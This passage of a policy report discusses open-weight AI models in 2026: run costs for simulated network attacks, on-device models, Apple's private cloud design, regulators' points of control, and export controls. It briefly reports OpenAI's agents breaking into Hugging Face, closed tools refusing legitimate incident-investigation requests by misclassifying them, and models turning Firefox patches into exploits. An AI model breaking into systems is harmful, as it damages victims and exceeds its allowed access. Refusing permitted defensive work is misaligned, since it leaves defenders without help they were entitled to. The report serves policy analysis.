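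Prices from 2026 support the exception more than the rule. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' list prices in July, this is what one run cost:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | 21 |
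| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

DeepSeek's model was less capable than the others on this test. The company has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, but even at the top of that range, a run would cost less than $6. List prices include each company's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of computation.

Epoch AI tested a more realistic kind of misuse. Programmers often publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw by studying the fix. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, which a criminal group could easily afford.

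The cost of equipment is not much of a barrier either. Renting 18 H100s, enough to hold Kimi K3, would cost $54 an hour at an assumed $3 an hour each. That is too expensive for a free public chatbot, but a small group with one target could afford it.

The original claim holds better for large-scale use. In Mozilla's survey, the most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure, named by 27% of developers. But Moonshot's chip shortage in July is also partly evidence against the claim. Opening the weights let other companies serve Moonshot's model on their own chips, so expensive inference made the release more useful to Moonshot.

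Ord makes a conditional argument, comparing a model that needs heavy inference with an equally good one that does not. Price lists cannot test this comparison directly. The evidence on hacking does not fit the conclusion regulators might draw from his argument, that they can worry less about open weights.

### Models on phones and laptops

A smaller model can run on the user's own device. The weights have to fit in its memory, along with everything else the device is doing. At 4 bits per weight, the sizes are as follows:

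| Weights in the model | Memory for the weights | Typical device |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A high-end phone or an ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming computer or a laptop with 32 GB |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | An expensive laptop or workstation with at least 64 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Several data-centre servers, or one of the largest |

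Speed depends mainly on how fast the device can read its memory, because it has to read every weight in use for each new token. The upper limit is roughly

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights in use

A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most 40 tokens a second with the 3-billion-weight model, which is faster than most people read. A laptop that reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most 10 tokens a second with 100 billion weights in use. Long reasoning is therefore slow on a small device, and Ord's point about inference does apply here.

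In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best models of late 2025. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model for a single graphics chip 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best model for a single server 10 points below.

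Models that fit on a phone are far less capable than the largest ones, but they are good enough for many uses. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Small models are also enough for some harmful uses. Image generators have run on home computers since 2022, so someone could make fake nude images from photographs of people without using Grok. Nobody else would see the request, and the authorities would learn of the image only if it circulated.

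Apple and Google build small models into their phones' operating systems and can replace or remove them in an update. Neither company needs to receive users' prompts, so it might be unable to tell a regulator how many people had asked such a model about medication doses. It could still hand over the model for testing, and the results would apply to every phone with the same version, because no hidden router could send a question to a different model.

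### Services the host cannot read

Phones sometimes need a larger model than they can hold. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to run such requests on its own servers without being able to read them. On Apple's description of the design, a request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains signed statements from several servers about the software they are running. This is a form of attestation.
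2. It compares the statements with a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
3. A relay run by another company passes the request on, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. A single-use token proves that the request comes from a genuine device without identifying its owner.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes both.

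Apple also removed the tools that engineers use to log in to a running server. Only measurements specified in advance can leave the machine. Most other hosts promise not to read the data they hold, but Apple's software is supposed to make reading it impossible, and outsiders can check much of that claim.

Researchers can inspect Apple's server software because Apple publishes every version in a log that it can add to but not secretly edit. They can also run the software on a Mac with a demonstration model, and Apple pays rewards for reports of serious flaws. If Apple ran a secret version that stored users' requests, phones would not send requests to it because its signature would not be in the log. This system still requires trust in Apple, which makes the chips, the phones and the keys behind the signatures.

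Meta announced a system similar to Apple's for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute that November. These go further than the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic developed for business customers in 2026. A bank that uses one of the business systems still has a record of its conversations, whereas Apple's design leaves no copy outside the user's device.

Apple would have nothing to preserve under an order like the one in the New York Times case. To comply with an order to start keeping requests, it would have to publish changed software, and researchers might notice the change. This would be a serious obstacle to secret government monitoring, which is partly the purpose of the design.

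Some safety controls can still work when use is encrypted. A classifier could run inside the protected server and block a dangerous answer without informing anyone. The published software could also count blocked requests and release only the total, and outsiders could verify that nothing else left the machine. A regulator would then have a better-supported figure than it gets from most hosts today. But neither the host nor the regulator could trace a person who made 300 attempts to get past the classifier, or link a series of innocent-looking requests.

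### What authorities can still control

| Point of control | Who acts | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Developer | Test first, remove dangerous training data, or keep the weights private | Weights already published |
| Large hosts | Hosting companies | Check customers, filter answers, keep logs, stop serving the model | Private servers |
| Model repositories | Hugging Face and similar sites | Remove the file | Copies already downloaded, and other sites |
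| App stores | Apple and Google | Remove an app in one country | The website and the weights |
| Cloud chips | Companies that rent out chips | Refuse a customer | Chips the user owns, and small rentals |
| The harmful act | Police, software makers, possible victims | Prosecute, repair flaws, guard the target | Plans that nobody has acted on |

A developer controls every copy of an open-weight model only until it releases the weights. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission could ask the developer to recall the model, and the developer could take down its own files, but it could not delete copies that others had downloaded.

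Cloud companies are a weak check on inference. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies only from about 760 H100s in one data centre. A Chinese company would need about 18 H100s to run Kimi K3 for a single operation.

Measures against the harmful act work whatever model the attacker used. If Firefox users received each patch on the day developers published it, GLM-5.3's attacks would lose most of their value. Prompt updates would also protect users against attackers who used a closed model or no model.

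#### Italy's order against DeepSeek

An order to an app's operator can fail to affect the underlying weights, as happened in Italy in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released its R1 model as a free app, a website and a set of weights that anyone could download. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

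The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. Its announcement gave no end date for the restriction. Italy's competition authority brought a separate case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed that case in January 2026 after the company accepted binding commitments.

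The Garante's order did not mention R1's weights, which remained on Hugging Face. An Italian company could download them and run the model on a server in Milan without sending personal data to China. This was consistent with the Garante's purpose, because data protection law concerns who handles people's information. But if the concern had been dangerous answers, the same order would have blocked the hosted version, where DeepSeek could add a filter, while leaving available the downloadable version, which no one could filter for all users.

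#### China's draft export controls

China's government has proposed to act earlier, when technology leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' access through a programming interface.

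China's approach is almost the reverse of the American order against Fable 5, which stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights had never left the host's servers. It fits the technology better, because a company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a hosted model but cannot take back weights that have been downloaded.

Of the 40 technologies China is adding to its export controls, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need permission. The bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

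The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so Kimi K3 should be unaffected. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a new model, whose technology is not public until release. If the first upload to Hugging Face counts as an export, the government would have a chance to stop it. In July, Trivium China, a research firm, had discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, and expected these talks to affect how Chinese companies release weights.

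*China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China has required advance registration for some transfers since the day of the draft controls. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later, so the interim rule has not stopped major releases.

### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights value independence from a handful of companies. A customer who has the files can keep using the same model for years, whereas a host can change or retire it. In June, French and British politicians complained that Washington had switched off their hospitals' tools, which could not have happened with a downloaded model. Mozilla also describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

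Privacy is another reason, since a hospital can process patients' records on its own machines without sending anything to an American company. Access to the weights also helps outside scrutiny, because some safety research requires it, including work at AISI. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included full information about the training data, so researchers can study what such a model does but often can't study why it learned to do it.

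Defenders also use open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some closed tools blocked requests for help with the investigation because their filters misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and contained the break-in, according to an industry alliance cited by 字母榜. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

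Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is also an AI company with unusually skilled staff, so its success is weak evidence of how a small hospital would fare.

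On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought a general ban but wanted safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Both positions broadly match commercial interests, since most signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more useful, while Anthropic sells access to a closed model.

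The US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. As of August, the White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release reportedly did not cover open-source models. This omission is odd because these are the models for which testing after release comes too late.

A general ban on open-weight models would sacrifice a great deal for limited protection. Most open models give criminals nothing beyond what they can already download, and an American ban would not bind developers in Beijing. Ansari cites research that similarly concludes that restricting open weights without controlling hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

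The case for control is much stronger for the rare model that would be the first downloadable one with a dangerous ability. Waiting a few months to publish it does its users little harm, because they can keep using the hosted version while defenders fix the flaws the model can find. A government could require an independent test for such models, and a delay if the result is bad. The requirement would have to apply in both the United States and China to do much good, because attackers can use a model published in either country.
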